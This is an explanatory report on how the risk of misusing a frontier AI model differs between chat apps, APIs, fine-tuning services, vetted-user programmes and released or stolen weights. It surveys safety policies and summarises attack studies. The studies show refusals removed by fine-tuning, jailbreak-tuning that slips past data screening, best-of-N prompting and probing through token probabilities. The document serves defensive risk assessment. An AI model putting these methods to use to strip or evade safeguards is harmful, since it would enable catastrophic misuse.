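# Assessing the risks of a frontier AI model across its access routes: chat, API, fine-tuning and released weights

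## Why the way a model is accessed changes its risk

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, usually a large language model that produces text, code or actions in response to instructions. Developers rarely offer such a model in only one form. It may be available through a public chat app, a programming interface (API) on which other companies build software, a service that lets customers train their own variant, and a restricted programme for users the developer has vetted. The developer's own staff also use it, often with fewer restrictions, and some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Each of these is an access route, and the routes differ in what a user can change and which protections against harmful use remain in place.

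The harms at issue are severe, such as help with a biological weapon or a destructive cyberattack. A developer has to assess whether a model is safe to offer separately for each access route, because a protection that works on one route may be missing from another.

### What stands between a user and a harmful answer

A trained model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds to an input. On most routes, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and users only send and receive text. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it without the developer. For this reason, Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, separated two kinds of risk in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public framework for managing catastrophic risks. Deployment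 risks come from people using a model, while containment risks come from someone, such as a thief, merely possessing it.

These protections are called safeguards. The innermost is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests on its own. This stops ordinary users who simply ask. The refusal behavior is stored in the weights, so it is present on every access route, but anyone who can change the weights can also alter it.

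Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that read the request, the answer or both, and block what they rate as harmful. They are meant to stop users who use prompts to get around the model's refusals. In plans Anthropic published in October 2024, the output classifier updates its score while the model generates the answer, so the system can act before the text is complete. Classifiers run alongside the model on the provider's servers, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

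Monitoring is slower but more thorough. In the same plans, a cheap model scans conversations after the fact and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model, and human reviewers take the difficult cases. This catches persistent attackers and tricks that nobody foresaw when training the classifiers. The developer can then close an account or fix a gap, provided it has records to review. Account checks and access limits also restrict who can use the model and how much they can do.

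A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. Many jailbreaks work for one request and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain. This makes it more useful for a weapons project, which raises a long series of questions. One person can also pass the method to thousands of others. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records a May 2025 judgement that large numbers of people are more likely to get hold of an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft of the weights.

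Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts with the answers they want, and training adjusts the weights until the model's answers resemble the examples. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores answers. The model makes several attempts at each prompt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so nobody has to write example answers.

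A low-rank adapter can do either while training far fewer numbers. It leaves a layer's original weights W unchanged and learns a small correction BA, the product of two narrow matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer and a rank (the width of the narrow matrices) of 8, that means training about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The provider can also store each customer's variant as a small file.

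Fine-tuning, with or without adapters, can override the refusal training stored in a model's weights. Anthropic judged in 2023 that safeguards of this kind could "almost certainly be fine-tuned away" for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train, and attack studies have since measured how little fine-tuning this takes. In a fine-tuning service, the developer trains and hosts the customised model without releasing its weights, so classifiers and monitoring can still operate even if the model no longer refuses, but an assessor has to check whether they do.

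### Capability and safeguards need separate tests

A capability test measures what a model could do for a malicious user if it had no safeguards, while a safeguard test measures what such a user can get from the model as deployed. People often confuse the two, but a reassuring result on one test does not imply one on the other.

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models by AI Safety Levels (ASL), modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. A model belonged at ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. The level applied even if the model met one of these criteria only after further training, better prompting or added tools, at a cost below 1% of the total training cost. Anthropic stated that safety features were likely irrelevant to this classification, since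 someone who stole the model could remove them by fine-tuning.

Refusals also distort capability tests. A model that declines a dangerous question scores nothing on it even if it could have answered, so the tester may underestimate its capabilities. Anthropic therefore assumed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that jailbreaks and theft could happen, and committed to testing the capabilities of models without safety mechanisms, with at least some basic fine-tuning to minimise refusals. It also left a margin in case a customer used its fine-tuning products to push a model over a danger threshold in the months after the test. Testers call a version trained to comply with every request a helpful-only model. They use it to estimate uplift, which is how much further a person gets with the model than with the other tools available to them.

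Safeguard testing takes place with the model's safeguards restored. It relies mostly on red-teaming, in which experts try to make the system assist harm as an attacker would. The question in the 2023 policy was whether the model could cause harm "under realistic circumstances", with its refusal training and misuse detection switched on. The result applies to the model with a particular set of safeguards, and that set changes with the access route.

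A small example with invented numbers shows by how much. Suppose the helpful-only version of a model can guide a person with basic training through a difficult step in producing a dangerous agent. That is the answer to the capability question, and it is the same on every route. Now suppose that a skilled attacker's prompt gets past the refusal training one time in 10 and past the classifiers one time in 20, and that the two failures are independent. In the chat app the attacker succeeds with

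1/10 × 1/20 = 1/200

of the attempts. That is 200 tries on average, nearly all of them failures that leave a trace for the monitoring team. On a fine-tuning service where the attacker has trained the refusals away and the classifiers still run, the figure is 1 in 20. With downloaded weights there is no classifier, the attacker removes the refusals at home, and the first attempt succeeds with nobody watching.

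The chat figure probably understates the risk because it assumes independence. A disguised request that gets past the model may well get past the classifier too, and an attacker who has found a universal jailbreak does not face the same 1-in-200 odds again with each new question. But the ranking of the routes by risk does not depend on the particular numbers. A tester who had examined only the chat app would have reported the lowest of the three risks.

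### The "all deployed modalities" clause

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective September 19, 2023, made testing every access route one of the conditions for deploying an ASL-3 model. It used the words "Red-team all deployed modalities", where "modality" means an access route. If Anthropic offered a fine-tuning API, released weights, or opened any other route that gave users more room to modify the model, the red-teaming had to include that route and still find no practically important catastrophic misuse.

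The company expected the tests to take at least many dozens of hours of work per topic from world-class specialists, possibly along with controlled experiments in which groups of similar expertise attempt a task with and without the model. It warned that the tests could be "difficult or impossible" to pass with released weights or unmoderated fine-tuning, because fine-tuning might remove safeguards so easily. Since a model had to pass before deployment, this came close to ruling out both routes for any model at that level. The company set much lighter requirements for the less dangerous ASL-2 models. It would filter customers' fine-tuning data for harmful content and run automated checks that the training had not degraded the model's harmlessness.

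The original wording never governed a release. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, and still held all its models to the ASL-2 standard in May 2025. It had already replaced the clause in October 2024, in version 2.0 of the policy. According to the changelog in its 2026 policy, the company wanted requirements that fixed the outcome and left the methods open. Systems with general access still had to pass intensive red-teaming, but a combination of access controls and monitoring replaced that requirement for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users.

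Version 2.2 requires red-teaming to show that attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" are highly unlikely to consistently get information from "any generally accessible systems" that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm. A public fine-tuning service is surely a generally accessible system, so the earlier requirement remains in substance for that route. The new text does not cover vetted-user programmes or internal use, and it drops the hours of expert work. A footnote leaves the level of access and the pass mark open, to be set partly according to the quality of the monitoring and how fast the company can respond to jailbreaks. The same footnote keeps the old warning almost word for word, but Anthropic adds that it applies to unmoderated fine-tuning access for "untrusted users".

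Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that a developer who pauses alone may let less careful competitors set the pace. Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, keeps this structure and contains neither the "all deployed modalities" clause nor the warning about fine-tuning and released weights. For models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe through "product surfaces" or theft of the weights.

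"Product surfaces" can reasonably cover a chat app, an API and a fine-tuning service, but the policy doesn't list them, so a developer could make the argument for the chat app and say little about the rest. The treatment of weights is odder, because the recommendation is meant for an industry in which some companies publish their weights, yet it mentions only theft. It seems to follow that a developer who must show that stolen weights would not raise the risk can hardly publish those same weights. Even so, the policy would be stronger if it explicitly mentioned publishing weights and said that the test may be impossible to pass in that case.

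In the 2026 versions, Anthropic's commitments for itself are organized by safeguard, not by access route. It promises classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, and continued red-teaming and bug bounties, which are cash rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company compared an automated red-teaming system with the bug bounties it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and declared its goal for internal red-teaming met. This is useful evidence about the classifiers, but it doesn't establish which routes they cover.

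Anthropic defends the looser form on the grounds that lists of specific controls for future models had proved too rigid. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was unpersuaded and called the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The policy does restore some accountability by requiring Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the safeguards on each model it covers and discusses how effective they are. But it does not require a breakdown by access route, so readers have to check whether each report includes one. Although the wording of the 2023 warning is gone, the technical reason for it still applies.

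### The order of an assessment

An assessor first lists every route by which anyone, including staff, can reach the model, and notes what users can change on each route and which safeguards remain. The assessor then tests what fine-tuning does to those safeguards, to learn how far refusal training can be trusted on routes where users can train the model. The next step is to measure how much uplift a helpful-only version of the model provides. If the uplift is negligible, the remaining work can be light. Otherwise, red-teamers attack the chat and API routes as real users would encounter them, and test the fine-tuning service before it opens. They will almost certainly find jailbreaks. Each jailbreak needs a severity rating, and the serious ones need a maximum response time, counted from a stated starting event to a verified fix. The developer has to measure its response times in practice as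 well as promise a limit. After these steps, the developer can decide which routes to open, to whom, and with which safeguards. Releasing weights requires the most caution because the developer cannot take them back.

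## Listing every access route and the safeguards that remain on it

An inventory of access routes needs one row for every combination of users, interface and safeguards. The developer's product list is a good starting point, but one product name can cover several combinations, and some of the least protected combinations have no product name.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes that developers of potentially dangerous AI systems keep control of those systems and let others use them without handing them over. The developer then has to limit what people can do with the system and stop them from undoing those limits by modifying or copying it. A well-run chat app does both, releasing the weights does neither, and a fine-tuning service prevents copying but not modification.

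*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. As access becomes more open, more outsiders can study a system, but the developer has less control over misuse. The levels help identify access routes, but a frontier model now often sits at several levels at once, and two customers at the same level can face quite different safeguards.

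### Four questions for each route

For each route, the assessor records what the user can change, which safeguards remain, who can see the logs (the stored prompts and answers), and whether the developer can withdraw access. The table gives typical answers, which the assessor should replace with verified facts about the model being assessed.

| Access route | What the user can change | Which safeguards still act | Who can see the logs | Can the developer withdraw access? |
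|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Prompts, uploaded files, a few settings | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring, account checks | Developer | Yes, account by account |
| API | Also the system prompt, conversation history and sampling | The same, but the developer may know only the customer and not the end user | Developer and customer | Yes, though this also cuts off the customer's own users |
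| Agents with tools | Also the tools, the material the model reads and the length of the run | As on the underlying route, plus any limits on the tools | Developer sees model traffic; operator sees what the tools did | Yes, but completed actions stand |
| Cloud platforms | Much the same as on the API | Refusal training; classifiers and monitoring if they run on that platform | Cloud provider, developer or both | Yes, sometimes only through the provider |
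| Customers exempt from data retention | As on the API | Refusal training, real-time classifiers, account checks | Customer, if it keeps its own | Yes, with less evidence of when to do so |
| Fine-tuning service | The weights, indirectly, through examples or a grader | Checks on training data; classifiers and monitoring if they cover customised models | Developer | Yes, including the customised model |
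| Vetted-user programme | As on the app or API | All except those the developer lifts for the group | Usually the developer | Yes, organisation by organisation |
| Internal use | Potentially everything | Access controls and staff monitoring | Developer | Yes, unless someone has copied the weights |
| Released weights | Everything | Refusal training, until the user removes it | Only the user | No |
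| Stolen weights | Everything | Refusal training, until the thief removes it | Only the thief | No |

The API row covers several powers. Customers write the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's first message), which the developer writes in a chat app. They can use it to give the model a role or a false account of who is asking. They can often also adjust sampling, the partly random choice of each next word. A higher "temperature" setting makes the answers more varied, so repeating a prompt turns up more of the answers the model can give.

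Some APIs also return token probabilities, the probability the model gave to each candidate for the next word or word fragment. An attacker can use them to tell whether a changed prompt has moved the model closer to complying, even while it still refuses. An assessor should record whether users can get these probabilities, and for how many candidates.

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps. People other than the user can also change its input, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page it will read. Its tools determine how much damage a harmful answer can do, so an agent that can run code on a live network should have its own row.

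### One model, two products: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products that run on the same weights. Fable 5 is open to the public. It has additional classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. When a classifier detects a request in its area, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic released Mythos 5 without the cyber classifiers to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, a vetted-user programme it runs with the US government.

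These two products need more than two rows because Anthropic also planned a programme for selected biology researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards. The launch post calls this configuration Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another. A row labelled only "Mythos 5" could therefore describe a model that helps with exploits and blocks virology, or the reverse. It is safer to record whether the classifier is on for each domain.

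The same classifier has different effects on different interfaces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products explains that the web, desktop and mobile apps automatically pass a flagged request to Opus and notify the user. The main API blocks the request by default and returns a refusal with a category, and developers who want a fallback have to set it up or opt in. A script on the API therefore receives a machine-readable signal each time an attempt fails, which probably makes automated probing easier.

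The inventory should also include the fallback model, Opus 4.8, because a user whose request triggers the classifier may still get an answer from it. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's tests support this more strongly for some tasks than for others. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials on a set of Firefox flaws, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The gap was much smaller for reproducing known vulnerabilities from a description, at 83.8% compared with 78.1%.

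For agents, the assessor also needs to know when a safeguard acts. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. If the safeguard acts only at turn 27, the user may keep whatever the agent produced in the first 26 turns, and the inventory should note this.

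Fable 5 is also available through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic commits to applying the same policies on every platform in *Covered Models*, a support page about its most capable models. An assessor should still check that it does. The first stage of the cyber safeguard is a probe that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while answering. The probe therefore needs access to the model's internals wherever the model runs, and a text filter at Anthropic's end could not replace it.

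Claude on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, counts as two access routes because custody of the logs depends on how customers reach the model. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic handles the stored data of customers who use Claude Platform on AWS, while the data of customers who reach the same model through Amazon Bedrock stays in AWS.

Anthropic can withdraw both products. In June 2026, after a US export-control order, it withdrew them for all users because it could not verify nationality in real time. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic gave July 1 as the date for restoring its own apps and API, but promised only to re-enable the cloud platforms as quickly as possible. A "yes" in the last column can hide such limits, so the assessor should find out whether the developer can cut off one group without cutting off everyone, and how long that takes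 on each platform.

### Programmes for vetted users

A vetted-user programme replaces some technical safeguards with a judgement about who can be trusted. The inventory should record who makes that judgement, what evidence applicants provide, and which safeguards the developer lifts. It should also record how many people have access, since "a small group of partners" can consist of large organisations. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* announced that Project Glasswing would take in approximately 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. Every employee of those organisations who has working credentials is a potential user, and so is anyone who steals those credentials.

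By September 2026, Anthropic had set up separate programmes for the two fields. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the Cyber Verification Program reduces the cyber safeguards for defensive security work, while the Life Sciences Verification Program adjusts the biology safeguards for professional research and leaves the other safeguards in place. Separate programmes are better than a single tier of trusted users because a bank's security team, for example, has no obvious need for help with virology. The cyber programme also covers less capable Opus and Sonnet models, so anyone compiling an inventory who looks for vetted users only under the Mythos name will miss some of them.

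OpenAI divides access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. In September 2026 it placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it planned to expand access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme named Daybreak. General users, Daybreak participants and the testers each need a row, and the Daybreak row will need revision whenever OpenAI loosens the safeguards. There may also be another variant, because Anthropic's comparison table for Mythos 5.2 contains a score for "GPT-6 Cyber" in the Astra column.

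### What zero data retention removes

Some business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. Real-time classifiers still work, but the provider can no longer compare requests with one another later.

Best-of-N jailbreaking shows why the comparison matters. The attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. A single attempt nearly always fails, but the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

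1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A reviewer with the stored requests would see 300 near-copies from one account and recognise the attack at once, whereas a classifier that judges each request separately has 300 chances to make a mistake. Anthropic gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as further examples of misuse that can be seen only across many requests. A developer without logs also cannot search past traffic to find out who has already used a newly reported jailbreak.

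For this reason, Anthropic introduced a 30-day minimum retention period for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability, on its own and partner platforms. Consumer plans did not change, because the company already stored their data. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged the content, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

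Anthropic soon made exceptions to the rule. When it released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it allowed eligible customers to use that model and Fable 5 with zero data retention until a replacement system was ready. It also lets companies with certain products built on Claude offer the option to their own business customers. In November, it allowed eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had zero data retention to keep it for Mythos 5.2. This last group deserves particular attention from an assessor because its members have reduced cyber safeguards and Anthropic has no stored traffic to search, so a great deal depends on how well they were vetted.

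The replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the prompts and answers can be stored in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The systems send any flags to the customer, whose staff review them, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data.

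This should restore much of what zero retention removes when the attacker is a thief with stolen credentials or a rogue employee, since the customer wants to catch both. It looks weaker if the customer organisation is the attacker, because the flags go to the people responsible. An assessor should ask what Anthropic learns about a serious flag, what it does if the customer ignores the flag, and whether the system can link accounts at different customers, since an attacker may spread requests over several accounts.

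Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on the design, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* rightly describes them as a self-selected group of large buyers. Their approval is good evidence that the system meets their privacy needs but much weaker evidence that it catches attackers, and Anthropic's announcement gives no detection rates. In November 2026 the company's product pages still described the system as upcoming. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, so the same questions apply to its business customers.

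### Routes that are easy to miss

Products built on a restricted model are easy to leave out of the inventory. Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches, runs on Mythos 5.2. Its users receive output from Mythos without having open-ended access to it, so the inventory should record what they can submit and what they get back. It should record the same for other companies' products that pass requests to a frontier model.

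Product lists also rarely include external testers. Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions of its models both with and without harmlessness training, and participants in its biological red-teaming generally used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5. Testers need this access to do their work, but it lets people outside the company use a version with fewer protections than any product on sale, so their accounts need an owner and an end date.

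Older model versions often stay available after a stronger one is released. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 4.6 has no cyber safeguards that block requests. Customers with existing zero data retention agreements can also keep them for earlier models. An old model may be too weak for this to matter, but that needs to be tested, and better tools can make it more useful to an attacker than it was at launch.

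Safeguards on the same route can also differ by account age. API customers can often edit the conversation history, including the model's own earlier answers. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it stopped new API accounts from editing the history while keeping the transcript of Claude's earlier thinking, because distillers had used this to extract that thinking. Existing accounts could still do so for the time being. A red-teamer who opens a new account would therefore test a stricter API than many customers have.

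Safeguards can change after launch even when the product name stays the same. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic revised its description of the classifier for frontier AI development to reflect a change in how that safeguard behaved. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August 2026 update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. By then, the fallback model for biology was Opus 5. Fable 5.1 then began to let all users find vulnerabilities in source code, though not develop exploits. These changes may well be sensible, since the original classifiers blocked a lot of harmless work. But a test result from June describes the June safeguards, so every row needs a date and should be reassessed whenever a classifier, fallback model or retention rule changes.

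An assessor should also list closed routes. Anthropic's list of platforms for Fable 5 includes neither a fine-tuning service nor downloadable weights. Each should be marked "not offered", with the date and the name of the person at the company who confirmed it, so that opening the route later triggers new tests.

Stolen weights need a row even though no developer offers them. Anthropic judged that highly sophisticated state attackers "could have a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards if they made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such attackers were prioritising this. The row cannot show how likely theft is, but it should give the security standard for the weights and list everyone who can copy them, including any cloud partner that hosts the model.

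Some cells will still be blank after the assessor has read the documentation and questioned the developer. A cautious assessor fills them by assuming that any unconfirmed safeguard is absent and that nobody is reading the logs, until a test on that route shows otherwise.

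## What fine-tuning does to a model's safeguards

The effects of refusal training are stored in the weights, so further training can undo them. An assessor needs to know how much training that takes, and experiments since 2023 suggest very little. Fine-tuning on one hundred harmful examples, and sometimes only ten, removes most of a model's refusals and costs between a few cents and a few hundred dollars. Harmless training data can also weaken refusals, though far less predictably. These experiments are weaker evidence of danger, because most of them measure whether a model answers a harmful request and not whether the answer would work.

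### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, studied two models then in wide use. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small model whose weights Meta had released, on their own machines. They tested both on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

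| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 harmless examples that teach an obedient persona | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions and answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions and answers) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
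| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The "before" figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the researchers also used in the test. Training GPT-3.5 on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. On Llama-2, the same attack took five gradient steps (small adjustments of the weights), whereas the developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to train the model to refuse.

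The ten persona examples contain no harmful requests or answers. They train the model to adopt a new identity and to begin its answers by agreeing, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them. GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate rose with longer training, from 7.3% after three passes through the examples to 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten, so a tester who stopped at three passes would have concluded that the refusals mostly held.

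The last three rows of the table matter for customers who mean no harm. The loss of refusals is smaller in these rows, but a company that tunes a model for customer service has no particular reason to look for it. In both models, refusals also declined more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, so an average across categories can hide a large loss in the one an assessor cares about.

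Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning also removed most refusals from GPT-4, the most capable model available in 2023. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of refusal training.) They trained GPT-4 on 340 harmful requests with answers from an uncensored version of Llama-2 70B, a weaker model. On 59 requests kept out of the training data, the share of harmful answers rose from 6.8% (4 requests) to 94.9% (56 requests). With so few requests, the true rate after training could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 98%, but that hardly affects the conclusion.

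Zhan and colleagues put the total cost below $245. Most of that went on writing the harmful requests, and they extrapolated the $63 for training from the price for GPT-3.5. They also wrote 16 harder requests on topics such as weapons and malware. The tuned model answered 10 of them directly and the other 6 after a few preparatory turns, while the original GPT-4 kept refusing those 6. Fine-tuning therefore weakened refusals on requests well beyond its training examples, but did not remove them completely.

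OpenAI responded by filtering some harmful training data. By the time Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) published *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, OpenAI's filter blocked the dataset that Zhan and colleagues had used. The paper examined three additions to GPT-4's interface, two of which created weaknesses without changing the model's weights. Assistants that could call outside software revealed which functions they had and executed arbitrary calls. Assistants that could search uploaded documents followed instructions hidden in those documents.

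The third addition was fine-tuning. OpenAI's filter rejected the purely harmful datasets for GPT-4, so the researchers fine-tuned it on harmless ones instead and tested the resulting models on 520 harmful requests.

| Harmless training data for GPT-4 | Number of examples | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8% |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 1.3% |
| Passages from books, which the model continues | 10,000 | 34.4% |
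| Book passages, then Alpaca | 11,000 | 80.8% |
| Harmless answers from a safety dataset | 100 | 71.2% |

These rates come from prompts that already contained the opening words of a compliant answer. Without those words, the model trained on book passages and Alpaca gave fully harmful answers to only 3.5% of the requests. The original GPT-4 kept refusing even with them. A safety check using only plain questions would therefore have passed a model that answered four out of five harmful requests when the opening words were added.

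Later readers have misquoted some of these results. The abstract says that as few as 15 harmful examples can remove core safeguards, but that number comes from an experiment on targeted misinformation. The researchers mixed 15 slanted answers about Hillary Clinton into 2,269 harmless examples, and the model became strongly biased against her. They did not test whether the fine-tuned model would help with weapons. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) credits Qi and colleagues with an 80.8% rate from ten harmless examples. That number matches the 11,000-example result in the table above, which also needed the modified prompts.

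Rates from different studies are not comparable either. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 1.8% in the main test by Qi and colleagues and 63.7% in the one by Pelrine and colleagues. The requests differed, but most of the gap probably comes from the added opening words. An assessor who reads that a model "reached 80%" should look for the untuned model's rate on the same prompts.

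### Jailbreak-Tuning

The early attacks led providers to screen training data more strictly. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) report that the attacks by Qi and Pelrine no longer work against current moderation systems. To find out whether the models behind those systems were any safer, they tested the strongest ones that customers could fine-tune from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their mini versions), Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash) and Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku). They ran fewer tests on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro because of the cost. Claude 3 Haiku was a small model from early 2024, so it barely counts as a frontier model.

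Jailbreak-tuning trains a model to comply with harmful requests that contain a particular jailbreak. The attacker adds the jailbreak wording to the harmful training examples, then uses the same wording when prompting the fine-tuned model. The researchers used 100 harmful examples and trained on the data three times. Harmful examples made up about 2% of each dataset, few enough to pass the screening at OpenAI and at Amazon's cloud service, which hosted Claude. Google's Vertex AI did not screen the data. Training a closed model cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

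To measure the effect, Murphy and colleagues used StrongREJECT, a set of 60 forbidden requests in six categories of harm. A grading model first decides whether each answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing it is. Scores run from 0 for a useless answer to 1 for one that looks maximally useful.

For nearly every model, the highest scores, 0.8 or more, came from fine-tuning on harmful examples that contained one type of jailbreak, prompts that set a model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the same examples without any jailbreak raised its score only to about 0.35. Adding an innocuous instruction about style to each example doubled that to 0.7 or more, which the researchers could not fully explain. Without fine-tuning, several strong jailbreak prompts scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. The attack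 on GPT-4.1, the newest model, took ten minutes of engineering work and less than an hour in total.

The researchers also varied the share of harmful data on two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Under some training settings, ten harmful examples among 5,000 removed almost all refusals. Jailbreak-tuning needed less data and less training than plain harmful examples to reach the same score, so its advantage is largest for an attacker who has few resources or must get past a strict filter.

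Screening still has some value. When Murphy and colleagues used only harmful data instead of the 2% mixture, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score was about 50 percentage points higher. A filter that forces an attacker to dilute the data would have prevented that gain. The gain for Gemini 2.0 Flash was only 10 to 20 points, because the diluted attack already worked so well. The researchers suggest that newer models may be becoming more vulnerable, but their evidence comes from a handful of models of different sizes, and I would not present this as an established trend in an assessment.

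Their finding that jailbreaks that work better as prompts also tend to work better in training is more useful, although it too rests on few data points. If it holds, the jailbreaks red-teamers find in the chat app are a good place to start when they test the fine-tuning service.

### What customers can still fine-tune

The models in these studies are now old, and the companies have not opened their newest ones to fine-tuning in the same way. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide listed only o4-mini, a small reasoning model. In June 2026, its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide listed GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions. Microsoft offered tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models in May 2026. Google Cloud offered it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite in December 2025. Anthropic lists no fine-tuning service for Fable 5.

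OpenAI is also closing its self-serve platform. According to OpenAI's timeline, organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model, on January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. An inventory row for this route should therefore give separate dates for the end of training and the end of use. Microsoft's schedule may differ.

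The newest evidence therefore comes mostly from released weights. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, none with more than about 8 billion weights. They tried 40 training configurations for each pairing of model and attack, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. At least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 for each of the 21 models, including variants that researchers had hardened against tampering. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most severe attack.

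Outsiders cannot run the same experiment on GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5, so any claim about how well their refusals would survive fine-tuning is an extrapolation. It seems fairly safe, because attackers with enough freedom to train a model have kept overcoming its refusals across three years, several companies and a wide range of model sizes. A developer who believes a new model is an exception should have to provide evidence.

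### When harmless data weakens refusals

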